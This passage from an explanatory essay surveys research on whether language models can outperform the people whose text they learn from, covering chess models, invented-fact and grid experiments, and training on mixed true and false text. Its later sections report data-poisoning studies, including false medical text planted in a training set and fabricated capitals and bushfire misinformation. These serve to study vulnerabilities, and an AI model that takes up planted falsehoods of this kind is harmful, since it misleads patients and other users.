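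They also proved that this problem can arise in a task with only one step. Suppose an accountant sees the answer at a glance in 99 cases out of 100 and works it out on paper in the other. A student that can't learn to see the answer at a glance might still learn the paper method, but may need about a hundred times as many records, because only one in a hundred shows it. If the accountant never works on paper, the student can't learn the method from any number of records.

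Live advice can help, because the student can attempt the paper method and the expert can judge it. But the expert has to judge the method by whether it works. An accountant who marks down long workings for their length would push the student towards short, wrong answers. Zhang, Gai and colleagues trained the same small model separately with two teachers and tested it on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. One teacher raised its score from 25.0 to 32.8 percent, and the other only to 27.1.

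However, a student can do well without writing like its expert. Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared the large model DeepSeek-R1-0528 with a much smaller model trained on its outputs. The two models' answers differed considerably in length and in how often they used words such as "wait", but their AIME scores were only 5.5 points apart.

Copying also works poorly when the expert acts on information that the record leaves out. Suppose a doctor sends pale patients to hospital, but the notes never mention how anyone looks. From the notes, the decisions seem random, and a model that copies them will send the right proportion of patients but often the wrong ones. After writing that a patient should go to hospital, the model may then treat its own decision as evidence and continue as if the patient were pale, because the patients the doctor sent always were.

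*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners that can't match their expert in every situation, for instance because the two observe different things. It argues that these learners need interaction to find out which of their mistakes lead to bad results. In the example, a doctor who corrects the model from the bedside will keep giving advice that looks random to it, because the advice depends on things the model can't see. A doctor who reads only the notes may instead tell the model to ask how the patient looks, which it can learn to do.

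### Stored transcripts and live correction

For long tasks, records of experts doing a job are different data from records of experts correcting someone else's attempt. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on software repairs, using the same 5,000 training tasks. Fine-tuning a student model on the teacher's attempts lowered its success rate on one test from 57.9 to 54.8 percent. Training on the teacher's scores of the student's attempts instead raised it to between 60.5 and 61.7 percent, depending on how training used the scores. Two other tests showed the same pattern. The teacher's attempts included failures, and He and colleagues expect that keeping only the successful ones would close part of the gap.

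Corrections can still help when they are stored in advance. He and colleagues also collected the student's attempts once, stored the teacher's scores, and trained the student on them. The student still improved, with less than half the computation. In *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that stored scores did slightly better than live ones on mathematics, but worse on coding for their smallest student. They warn that reusing the scores also repeats the teacher's mistakes throughout training.

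Many expert interactions online are corrections of this kind. When a programmer on a forum repairs a beginner's code, the thread shows an expert fixing mistakes that no expert would have made. This is much like one round of DAgger with a human learner, and it should help a model to the extent that the model makes the same mistakes as beginners. A polished worked case contains no such mistakes, so it doesn't show how to fix them. That is a loss in a task of a hundred steps, where we can't assume that experts are flawless or that models can copy them exactly.

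Pretraining text can't include an expert's responses to mistakes a new model hasn't made yet. Developers have to collect those responses once the model exists, and for a 100-step task, an expert may have to judge a hundred situations in a single attempt by the model. Reinforcement learning takes less expert time because it doesn't need an expert at each step.

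## Experiments with simulated experts and novices

It is hard to test whether a model trained on web text has outperformed its sources, because nobody knows how skilled most of the people who wrote the text were. Several research groups have therefore trained small models on records of people whose skill they could measure, or on text from sources they invented.

### Chess players of known strength

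This line of work began with chess, where regular online players have a rating that rises when they win and falls when they lose. Zhang and colleagues, who proved the results on voting described earlier, started with about a billion games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated 1,000 or below, and others with limits of 1,300 and 1,500. The average player is rated about 1,500.

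Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in a list of moves, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The text gave the moves and the result but no ratings, and nobody told the models the rules or showed them a board. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three difficulty settings. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

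At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, well above any player whose games they had learned from. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a limit of 1,500 only matched the players it had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to voting: the model in effect plays the move that most 1,000-rated players would choose. The idea for the experiment came from an earlier model, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1,100 to 1,200 and plays at about 1,500.

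If this explanation is right, a low temperature should help mainly in the few positions where a blunder would seriously hurt the chance of winning. To check, Zhang and colleagues took the moves that the 1,000-limit model made at a temperature of 0.001, drew a hundred alternatives to each at a temperature of 1, and used Stockfish to evaluate them all. The lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. It also raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's top-ranked move from 23 to 30 percent.

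They attribute the failure of the 1,500-limit model to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a 1,500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1,500 is not like a 2,000-rated player who makes random errors. In positions that came up more than a hundred times, players in the 1,500-limit games did disagree less about which move to play than players in the other two sets. But this measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where positions rarely repeat. It also counts any disagreement, including a choice between two equally good openings, so it can't show whether players made the same mistakes.

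The models may also have been too small. All three ended up near 1,500, as one would expect if a model of this size can't play much better than that, whoever it learns from. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a model of the same size on games with an average rating of 1,690 and judged that it played below that level. Training a larger model on the 1,500-limit games would help separate the two explanations.

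Zhang and colleagues describe their result as "just denoising of errors", not new reasoning. Lowering the temperature also improved several language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, but that experiment compared each model with itself at different temperatures, so it doesn't show that any of them outperformed the people who wrote its training text.

### Invented facts and three ways to combine sources

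A chess rating doesn't measure which things a player knows, but Abreu and colleagues could control what each of their sources knew because they invented the facts. They took the structure of a real database of facts and had a language model replace all the names with made-up ones. The resulting database had about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Each simulated source believed some of these facts and a false version of each of the others, such as a different place of death. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs the sources wrote about their beliefs, then asked it to complete each fact. Since the names were new, GPT-2 could not have learned the answers before fine-tuning.

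They describe three ways a model can surpass its sources. One of them, "skill denoising", is the removal of independent errors, as in the chess experiment. To test it, they gave every source the same share of correct beliefs and had them all write equally often about everything. With 100 sources who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model got more than 80 percent right at a temperature of zero, but close to 20 percent at a temperature of 1.

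The number of sources matters a great deal. If there were only five, about a third of the facts would be unknown to all of them, and where one source did know the right answer, it would often tie with the wrong ones. With a hundred sources, about 20 agree on Glimmerhold's real place of death, while the other 80 name many different places.

"Skill selection" is how a model can benefit from people writing mostly about what they know. With two experts, each must tend to answer more often where they are better than the other. This is the condition given in the previous discussion of voting, and it is Theorem 2.1 in Abreu and colleagues' paper. A perfect copy of a doctor and a lawyer differs from the doctor only on the questions that the lawyer answers, so it beats the doctor only if the lawyer does better on those questions, on average. Likewise, it beats the lawyer only if the doctor does better,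 on average, on the questions that the doctor answers. Adding these two requirements proves the theorem.

The sum in the theorem's condition can hold even when one of the two requirements fails, so the theorem offers no guarantee. If the doctor knew more than the lawyer about everything, including law, every answer from the lawyer would lower the copy's score below the doctor's. But the condition would still hold if the doctor answered most of the questions where the gap between them was largest.

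To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each source knowledge of either 1 or 10 percent of all the facts, concentrated in particular areas. A source wrote down a fact with probability

p = αs + (1 − α)

where s is the chance that the source is right about facts in that area, and α measures how far sources keep to what they know. At α = 1, a source who knows nothing about an area never writes about it. At α = 0.8, the same source writes about a fifth of the facts there. Accuracy rose with α and came close to 100 percent when there were enough sources.

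This is less favourable to selection than it looks. Suppose each source knows 1 percent of the facts perfectly and nothing about the rest. At α = 0.8, each source makes about 20 false statements for every true one. A model can still learn the right answers if the false ones vary from source to source, and Abreu and colleagues appear to have drawn the wrong beliefs at random in this experiment too. But selection was meant to cope with shared misconceptions. If everyone outside an area shared the same wrong belief about a fact, the right answer would be more common only if α were above about 0.99, which would require people to stay almost completely silent about things they don't understand.

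"Skill generalization" is needed when no source has the answer. For example, one source includes the fact that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another includes the fact that Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government there. Working out who governs the place where Glimmerhold died requires both facts. This resembles Cunningham's example of Anna and Ben, whose combined notes gave an answer that neither would have reached alone.

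Abreu and colleagues trained a larger model, with a billion parameters, on single facts and on 80,000 two-step questions that a single source could answer. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It got 34 percent of the two-step questions that no single source could answer right, while a crude shortcut would get 20 percent by always naming the entity of the right type that appears most often with the second relation. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the model's score to 37 percent.

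They had argued that a model should learn to combine facts once it has seen more two-step examples than there are single facts, because storing the facts and a rule for combining them is then simpler than storing every answer. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, so it seems to have met this condition, unless the rule is very hard to learn. The model still failed on about two thirds of the questions.

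The model did much better, scoring above 60 percent, when it could write down the intermediate step. After writing "Galadron Abyss", it only had to recall who governs Galadron Abyss, which one of the sources had written about. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns generalization back into selection.

### An expert who corrects a novice

*Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data* (Yu, Kaushik and Thompson, 2026) simulated an expert who helps someone, which neither of the previous two experiments did. This makes it the most direct test of expert interactions.

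The task is to cross a grid of 20 by 20 squares from a start to a goal. An ordinary move subtracts one point, a move onto a hazardous square subtracts 20, and reaching the goal adds 100. The hazards fill up to four rectangular zones. The expert knows where they are and takes the best route around them. The novice knows where the goal is and heads straight for it, ignoring the hazards. After the novice has made two moves in a row inside a hazard, the expert takes over and finishes the route. If the novice's route misses the hazards, the expert never steps in.

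Yu and colleagues made ten such grids. For each, they trained one small model on 100,000 of the expert's routes and another on 100,000 of the novice's routes with the expert's corrections. The training records gave only the start, the goal, and the sequence of positions and moves, without a map.

| Test | Model trained on the expert alone | Model trained on the corrected novice |
|---|---|---|
| The novice's route happens to be safe | Generally takes the best route | Generally takes the best route |
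| The novice's route crosses a hazard | Generally avoids the hazard | Produces a valid route but does not learn to avoid the hazard |
| The start is inside a hazard | Fails to produce a valid route | Sometimes takes the best route, and more often a valid one |

The models trained on the expert alone failed to recover because the expert never enters a hazard, so its records contained no examples of leaving one. DAgger fills this gap, and the novice's records did too, even though none of them started inside a hazard. But the novice also walked into hazards in those records, and the models learned to do the same.

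Training on mistakes doesn't always have this effect. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, inserted errors into written solutions to artificial school mathematics problems. Each error was the start of a calculation that the solver could not do yet, immediately followed by a marker retracting it. In the most extreme version, each step had a 50 percent chance of being preceded by an error. On one set of hard problems, a model trained on these solutions scored 94 percent, while a model trained on the same amount of error-free text scored 78 percent. Models trained with a 20 percent error rate hardly ever made such errors, and backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average.

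The main difference from the grid is that these errors were random. Ye and colleagues give the example of a step with two correct options and eight possible errors. Even if an error occurs half the time, each correct option has a probability of 25 percent and each error about 6 percent, so the most probable next step is correct. The novice in the grid always makes the same mistake, so that mistake is the most probable move whenever novices write most of the records. Also, the marker in the mathematics text came immediately after each error, whereas the expert in the grid took over without comment after two bad moves.

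### Adding source labels

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues mixed expert routes and corrected novice routes in various proportions and labeled the source of the moves. They put one token before the expert's moves and another before the novice's, so the label changed where the expert took over. The two tokens had no meaning to the models before training.

When 500 of the 100,000 training records (0.5 percent) were expert routes, models trained with labels took the best route past a hazard about 30 percent of the time if the prompt included the expert label. Models trained without labels almost never did.

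The success of the unlabelled models rose in direct proportion to the share of expert routes. Yu and colleagues explain that without labels, a model can produce the expert's behaviour only as often as it occurs in the training data. The start and goal don't show who is walking, so the model can rely only on that frequency.

This explanation fits a temperature of 1, but Yu and colleagues always took the most probable next token. At that setting, a model that had learned the records' proportions perfectly would follow the novice until experts wrote more than half of the records, then switch to the expert. The rise may have been gradual because the models rarely saw enough routes between the same two points to learn whether the novice's or the expert's was more common. Each grid has roughly 120,000 possible pairs of start and goal, so most pairs appear once or not at all in 100,000 records.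 A model may instead have followed whichever similar route it had seen.

The labelled models also failed completely when the prompt had no expert label, probably because every route they had seen in training came after a label. When Yu and colleagues hid some of the labels at random, the models matched the unlabelled models without a label in the prompt and still did better with the expert label. Labelling only some of the text may therefore be safer than labelling all of it.

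To test whether the corrections mattered, they replaced the corrected novices with novices who walked on to the goal without help. When experts wrote 5 percent of the records or less, the models learned to avoid hazards better from corrected novices than from uncorrected ones. With more expert records, the corrections made no difference. Corrected routes are about 6 percent longer on average, so they supply more text, but the advantage remained when both sets contained the same amount.

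So examples of an expert leaving a hazard helped the models learn to avoid entering one. The models were also trained on more expert moves than the figure of 0.5 percent suggests, because the expert finished many of the other records and those moves carried the expert label too. A web archive would be much less useful if experts wrote 0.5 percent of its text and nobody corrected the rest.

### Skill labels on human players

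The grid's labels are always accurate, and its novices all reason the same way. Chess ratings are more realistic labels because they describe real people with varied weaknesses.

Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a model that takes a chess position and a player's rating and predicts the move a player with that rating would make. They collected more than a million positions where the model blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one. They then tested whether simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal state. The classifiers' accuracy was about 96 percent and barely changed with the rating.

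The model therefore still represents the threat when it plays the novice's move. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal state into a move. For ratings below 1,200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 percent. In this respect the model is like Yudkowsky's actress. But the model could already solve all of the positions when given a high rating, so the experiment doesn't show how much chess it knows overall.

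A rating label can't make up for skill that the model never acquired. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million games, each labeled at the start with both players' ratings. Allie has 355 million parameters, seven times as many as the earlier chess models. They tested it online against people rated up to about 2,500, which only 0.4 percent of Lichess players exceed. A version that looked ahead by trying out sequences of moves was an even match for these opponents. Versions that played predicted moves without looking ahead did substantially worse, including one that always chose the most likely move of a 2,500-rated player.

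Allie still learned everything from people, because its search relied on predictions of who would win that it had learned from the results of human games. But imitation alone doesn't use those results, and the search also took extra computation at each move. The results and the extra computation together got Allie to a level of play that labels and copying had not produced.

A model can also learn to estimate a writer's skill from text that has no skill labels. Karvonen's chess model received no player ratings, yet a classifier that read its internal state could distinguish players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for an untrained network. Karvonen then shifted the model's internal state in the direction associated with strong players. This raised its win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7 to 43.2 percent in games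 that began with 20 random moves, but only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent in normal games.

The difference probably arises because random moves look like bad play, so the model predicts more bad play. Shifting its internal state removes that tendency. A language model might similarly answer a confused question as a confused person would, though experiments on a chess model can't establish that.

Knowing which texts share an author may be enough to estimate each author's expertise. *REALM* (2026) describes a way to fine-tune language models on answers from several annotators when the training procedure knows who gave each answer but not how good each annotator is. It estimates each annotator's expertise by treating every answer as a mixture of the correct one and a uniformly random guess. This works when annotators' errors are independent, but if many annotators share a misconception, their agreement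 could make them look like the experts.

### From toy settings to real text

The three main studies differ most in the kind of error that their sources make.

| Study | Errors in the data | What helped | What the models still could not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Zhang and colleagues | Blunders that vary between players | A low temperature | Play much above 1,500 |
| Invented facts, Abreu and colleagues | Wrong beliefs drawn at random | A low temperature, sources who write about what they know, and written-out steps | Reliably combine facts from two sources |
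| Grid, Yu and colleagues | The same mistake by every novice | Source labels and an expert cue | Avoid hazards reliably when expert routes were rare |

Always choosing the most probable answer removed varied errors in the chess and invented-fact experiments, but it didn't remove the novice's mistake in the grid, where that mistake was the most common behaviour. This matches the theory's distinction between independent and shared errors. However, the researchers either decided in advance how the sources would go wrong or chose a game in which careless blunders are common. Their results show what follows from each pattern of error but don't measure how common each pattern is in writing about medicine or law.

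Labels were also easier to get than they are for online writing. A chess site calculates ratings from thousands of games, and Yu and colleagues knew who made every move because they had programmed both players. People who give medical advice on forums have no comparable rating.

A more basic difference is that the record of a chess game contains everything the players did, though not what they were thinking. The record of a route across a grid is just as complete, but a doctor's letter leaves out most of what the doctor saw and did. The chess and grid experiments therefore assume that experts' records show their competence, which is one of the premises in dispute.

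In other ways, toy settings may make learning harder than it is from real text. GPT-2 couldn't detect a wrong place of death, because Glimmerhold doesn't exist and nothing else in the training data could contradict the claim. Real facts are connected, so a model trained on text about blood flow and choking has some evidence against the advice to tilt the head back during a nosebleed, even if most people give that advice. Real experts also explain their corrections. A programmer who fixes a beginner's code on a forum often says what was wrong with it, while the expert in the grid walks the rest of the way without explaining the beginner's mistake.

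Yu and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment by training models on real conversations, varying who corrects whom and whether the text shows each speaker's expertise. This would test whether explanations let a model learn from a novice's mistake without copying it, even when every novice makes the same mistake.

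## Experiments that mix true and false text in training

If training text solves the same problem twice, once correctly and once with a mistake, a model that copied the text perfectly would give each solution half the probability. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether trained models give the correct solution more than half, and whether the result depends on the kind of mistake.

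### Random and consistent mistakes in mathematics

The experiment was based on the idea that training favours compact descriptions of the text. Correct solutions all follow from the same rules of arithmetic, so a model can store the rules instead of the answers. Random mistakes follow no rule, so a model has to memorise each one separately. But a consistent mistake, such as always dropping a minus sign, also follows a rule, which may take as little capacity to store as the correct one. If so, models should filter out random mistakes but not consistent ones.

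Krestnikov generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared in the training text once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the mistakes were random, and in another all the mistakes on each type of problem followed a single false rule.

Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution and counting how often the correct one gets the higher probability. This flatters the model whenever a mistake can take several forms. Suppose a model has learned that half the solutions are wrong, but not which mistake goes with 17 × 6. It gives 102 a probability of 50 percent and spreads the other half over ten wrong answers, 5 percent each. It then wins every comparison by ten to one, although it has only reproduced the frequencies in its training text. Krestnikov's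 corrected measure adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

In the example, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50 percent. A perfect copy gets this score no matter how many forms the mistake can take.

| Parameters | Random mistakes, usual test | Random mistakes, corrected share | Consistent mistakes, corrected share |
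|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

The last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter solutions get higher probability whether or not they are right.

With random mistakes, the largest of these models favoured the truth by 9 points, compared with 37 on the usual test. The smaller models scored below 50 percent partly because they were bad at arithmetic. A model with 3.5 million parameters reached only 64 percent even after training on a related set of problems with no mistakes. With consistent mistakes, no model favoured the truth. Larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, did no better. They favoured the truth in 55 to 57 percent of cases with random mistakes and 49 to 51 percent with consistent ones.

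The paper's first version presented compactness as the cause, but Krestnikov has since withdrawn that claim. Using two false rules for each type of problem instead of one raised the usual test's result from 47 to 79 percent, but the corrected share stayed at 48 percent. Making a false rule less compact didn't raise the corrected share either.

The result did change depending on whether a model could predict the wrong answer from the problem. In one test, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which wrong answer the text gave. Models could learn this pattern, and the correct share fell to about 44 percent. They may only have become less sure of their arithmetic, since the correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the text. In an exception to the main result, models favored the truth by about 6 points over one consistent rule that made only the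 first multiplication in each solution wrong. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

An advantage of 9 points is modest, but random mistakes also split the vote among different wrong answers. When Krestnikov had the models write solutions by always taking the most probable next token, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random mistakes solved 53 percent of the problems, against 36 percent for those trained with consistent mistakes. At 12 million parameters, they solved 47 and 32 percent, even though the corrected share showed no preference for the truth at that size. Much of the practical benefit therefore seems to come from the mistakes differing from each other, as the theory of voting predicts, and less from any tendency of training to favour what is true.

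### Random tokens in GPT-2's training

Peng and Jin (2025) describe language models as "remarkably resilient" to bad data in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on about 9 billion tokens of web text and corrupted up to half of the tokens it had to predict. With half corrupted, its loss on clean text rose from 4.1 to 5.2 bits (2.87 to 3.59 nats).

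However, the errors were random tokens rather than false statements. At each corrupted position, the software left the preceding text alone and replaced the next token with one drawn from the whole vocabulary. After "The First World War ended in", the model might have had to predict "banana". With about 50,000 tokens to draw from, each wrong token came up only about once in 100,000 times, so these errors were about as harmless as independent errors can be.

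A rise of one bit means that the model gave the actual next token about half as much probability as before. A model that matched the corrupted data perfectly would show the same rise, because it would assign half its probability to random tokens. The model therefore seems to have learned ordinary text almost as well as it would have from clean data, and sampling at a low temperature should remove most of the difference.

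This took extra computation. Peng and Jin doubled the total training so that the model still trained on as many correct tokens, and they averaged each parameter update over twelve times as many examples. They explain that correct examples push the parameters in similar directions while random ones push them in unrelated directions, so the random pushes largely cancel out.

None of this establishes that the model retains facts. Like the diagnosis in a consultation letter, facts take up very few of the tokens over which the loss is averaged. Suppose one token in 500 states a fact, and the model's probability for each of those tokens falls from 50 percent to 0.5 percent. The model has practically lost the facts, but its average loss has risen by only 0.013 bits per token.

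Peng and Jin trained image classifiers on data with either random label errors or consistent ones, which always replaced one class with the same other class. When a third of the labels were wrong, the type of error made little difference. On a set of images in ten classes, accuracy was 89 percent with random errors and 88 percent with consistent ones. When half the labels were wrong, accuracy was 85 percent with random errors but only 41 percent with consistent ones. With consistent errors at that rate, the right label and the wrong one are equally common, so neither has a majority.

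### Overwriting facts that a model has learned

GPT-2 and the mathematics models were trained from scratch. A model that has already learned a fact might be harder to mislead. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested this in *Layer of Truth* by continuing the pretraining of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models. The new text covered 52 mostly well-known facts in styles ranging from forum posts to encyclopedia entries. Some passages stated the fact, and the rest a plausible falsehood, such as that Marseille is the capital of France.

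When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. That rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and to over 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. (The paper's abstract also gives a rate of over 55 percent for the half-false mix, but its detailed results don't support this.) The share of answers that matched neither version hardly changed, so the models switched from the true answer to the false one instead of becoming less definite. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, had the highest rate of false answers.

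A model may answer one question falsely but related questions correctly, or the reverse. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country about its capital, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. They also trained the same models on an equal number of true statements. In direct comparisons, the models trained on false statements rated the false capital above the true one 96 to 100 percent of the time.

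Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' answers in a game. A program lays out eight city cards and asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. It picks the card that best fits the answers. The program picked the false capital in only 3 to 21 percent of games, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than after truthful training, but the share of correct picks fell by 3 to 26 points. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the best match may be a third city.

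Correcting the fact did not always repair the decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained one model further on true statements, and it again rated the true capital higher at least 96 percent of the time. But when the earlier false statements had *replaced* true ones, the model's answers led to the right card in only 10.8 percent of games, slightly less than the 12.5 percent expected by chance. A model given the same correction but no false training reached 88.4 percent.

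The corrected model rarely led to the false capital either. Its yes-or-no answers had become almost random, so the problem was more that it had lost the ability to use the fact in this form than that it still believed the false version. When the false statements had appeared beside true ones, the game result after correction was 82.7 percent. Web text usually contains both versions of a disputed fact, so this result is probably the better guide to pretraining, although each result comes from only three runs.

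Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires in January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. A model trained on the posts asserted in 15 of 36 summaries and briefings that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight. When the researchers rewrote the posts with the correct number, 24, but kept the wording about arrests for arson, 58 percent of answers still made the false claim.

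### Small amounts of medical misinformation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack by putting false medical text into a popular training dataset, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, reports that false text making up as little as 0.001 percent of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. A significant increase isn't necessarily large, so this doesn't mean that most of the models' medical answers became dangerous.

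False text did measurable harm at one part in 100,000, yet GPT-2 coped with random tokens in half of its training targets. This is probably partly because the false text was concentrated on a few subjects. Suppose a dataset has 100 billion tokens, of which 2 million are about the side effects of a particular vaccine. Adding false text equal to 0.001 percent of the dataset means adding a million tokens. If they are all about those side effects, a third of the dataset's text on the subject is now false.

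*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) counted documents already in open training datasets that support debunked medical claims, such as that chelation therapy (a treatment for metal poisoning) cures cancer. Models appeared more likely to repeat a claim if a larger share of the documents supported it. This is only a correlation, and claims with more supporting documents may also differ in other ways, such as how plausible they sound.

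The models also did not simply repeat what they had read. When asked directly whether there was evidence for such claims, four general-purpose models rejected them in 85 percent of answers and supported them in 10 percent. Models adapted for medicine did no better. They supported the claims in 17 percent of answers to direct questions and in 27 percent when the question assumed that the claim was true. All of these models had been fine-tuned, which may explain some of the rejections.

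### Learning which sources to rely on

Labels showing who made each move helped models in the grid experiment, and web pages already carry a kind of label in their address. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, tested whether a label can protect useful text from junk. They trained models on invented biographies. One token in eight came from a useful set, in which the model saw each biography 100 times. The rest came from a pool of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. This junk did not contradict the useful text, but the model had no chance to learn the biographies in it.

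The junk reduced how much the model learned per parameter from the useful biographies by a factor of up to 20. When each useful biography was repeated 300 times instead of 100, the reduction was a factor of 3. Allen-Zhu and Li then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what the token meant. With the token, the reduction fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 at 100 repetitions, and disappeared at 300. They suggest that a domain name such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect in real text.

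This supports Karpathy's complaint that junk wastes a model's capacity, and offers a partial remedy. But the label marked text that came up often, which isn't necessarily true. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing truth. They gave famous people made-up aliases and wrote definitions stating which alias belonged to whom. Each definition began with one of two random character strings, each representing a different source. Definitions from the first source always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those from the second never did.

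The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any accompanying questions and answers. When they later asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on definitions from the previously reliable source. So the label changed how much the model learned from new text, not just which writer it imitated. The effect was small. In the alias experiment, it first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters, though a much smaller model showed it weakly on a simpler task with numbers. The effect also weakened when each parameter update averaged over more examples.

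However, when the labels were right 95 percent of the time, the model relied on them so heavily that it used false definitions from the good source more than true ones from the bad source. A model could likewise give extra weight to a medical journal's occasional errors.

Models may not need explicit labels to tell true text from false. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed that writers who are usually right share other traits, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to recognise this kind of writer, which they call a truthful persona, and predict true statements from that writer even on a new subject.

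They tested this by fine-tuning Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. On unrelated questions of the same kind, the share of answers that human judges rated truthful rose from 32 to 58 percent. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the share to 7 percent. The fine-tuning data contained almost no information relevant to the test questions, so fine-tuning must mostly have changed which answers the model gave rather than the information it had learned.

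However, a model could also do better just by learning to say "no" more often, because many of the questions contain a false assumption. On a second set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 percent, which is within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31 percent. The evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less truthful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it can make one more truthful.

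Joshi and colleagues also trained small models on arithmetic by simulated writers, some of whom misunderstood what the symbols meant. In one version, each writer in the training data was either mostly right about all the symbols or mostly wrong about all of them. When a new writer had been right about three symbols, the model predicted correct answers on a fourth. In another version, each writer in the training data was right about only some symbols, and the model predicted wrong answers on the fourth symbol even for a new writer who had been right about the other three.

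Real experts may be closer to the second version, since a good cardiologist can be wrong about tax law. But medical writers who are right about the heart may still tend to be right about the lungs, so the mechanism could work within a field even if it fails across fields.

The clues that models use to recognise a good source can also be superficial. Krestnikov cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models trained on conflicting text followed the more formal and polished version. This preference favours a medical journal over a careless forum post, but it also favours well-written but false medical advice.

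### Why some studies find robustness and others find harm

The consistency of the errors matters more than their number. When Krestnikov's training text contained four different random mistakes for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter models gave the correct solution a share of 36 percent, although it made up 20 percent of the text's solutions. But when a single false rule supplied 60 percent of the solutions, the models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs.

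How often a fact appears also matters, because a few false pages have little effect on a fact that thousands of pages state correctly. Churina and colleagues' finding that facts common in ordinary text changed more than specialised ones need not contradict this, because their models were trained on the false passages after pretraining, when training no longer included the many pages that state the common facts correctly. Later training on other subjects doesn't necessarily undo the damage. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training on text that left out the affected countries, the number of answers naming the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals did suppress these answers.

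Finally, the studies measured different things. A model can lose a fact without a clear change in prediction loss, and a direct question can fail to detect a wrong decision. In the bushfire study, Tian and Rizoiu asked the models how many people police had charged, then checked whether the answer was above 50 and above 100. As training continued, the models switched from 183 to other numbers that were also too high. Answers of exactly 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, which alone would suggest recovery, while wrong results on the two checks rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The posts explain only part of this error, since models trained on neutral text got 68 of the 96 checks wrong. Models trained on corrected posts got 48 wrong, and none of the models gave the true number, 24, at the end of training.

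## Surveys of how accurate online text is

In those experiments, researchers chose how much of the training text was false and whether the errors were consistent with each other. On the real web, they have to measure both. The objection to learning from online text depends on the assumption that most of it is wrong, but few studies have counted errors in anything close to a random sample.

### What training collections contain

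In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of web text from Common Crawl into 24 types of page, after removing duplicates and obvious junk. They had a large language model label a sample, then trained a small classifier to reproduce its labels. The two models agreed on about 92 percent of the pages where the large model was confident.

| Type of page | Share of the text |
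|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% |
| Product pages | 11.5% |
| News articles | 9.0% |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3% |
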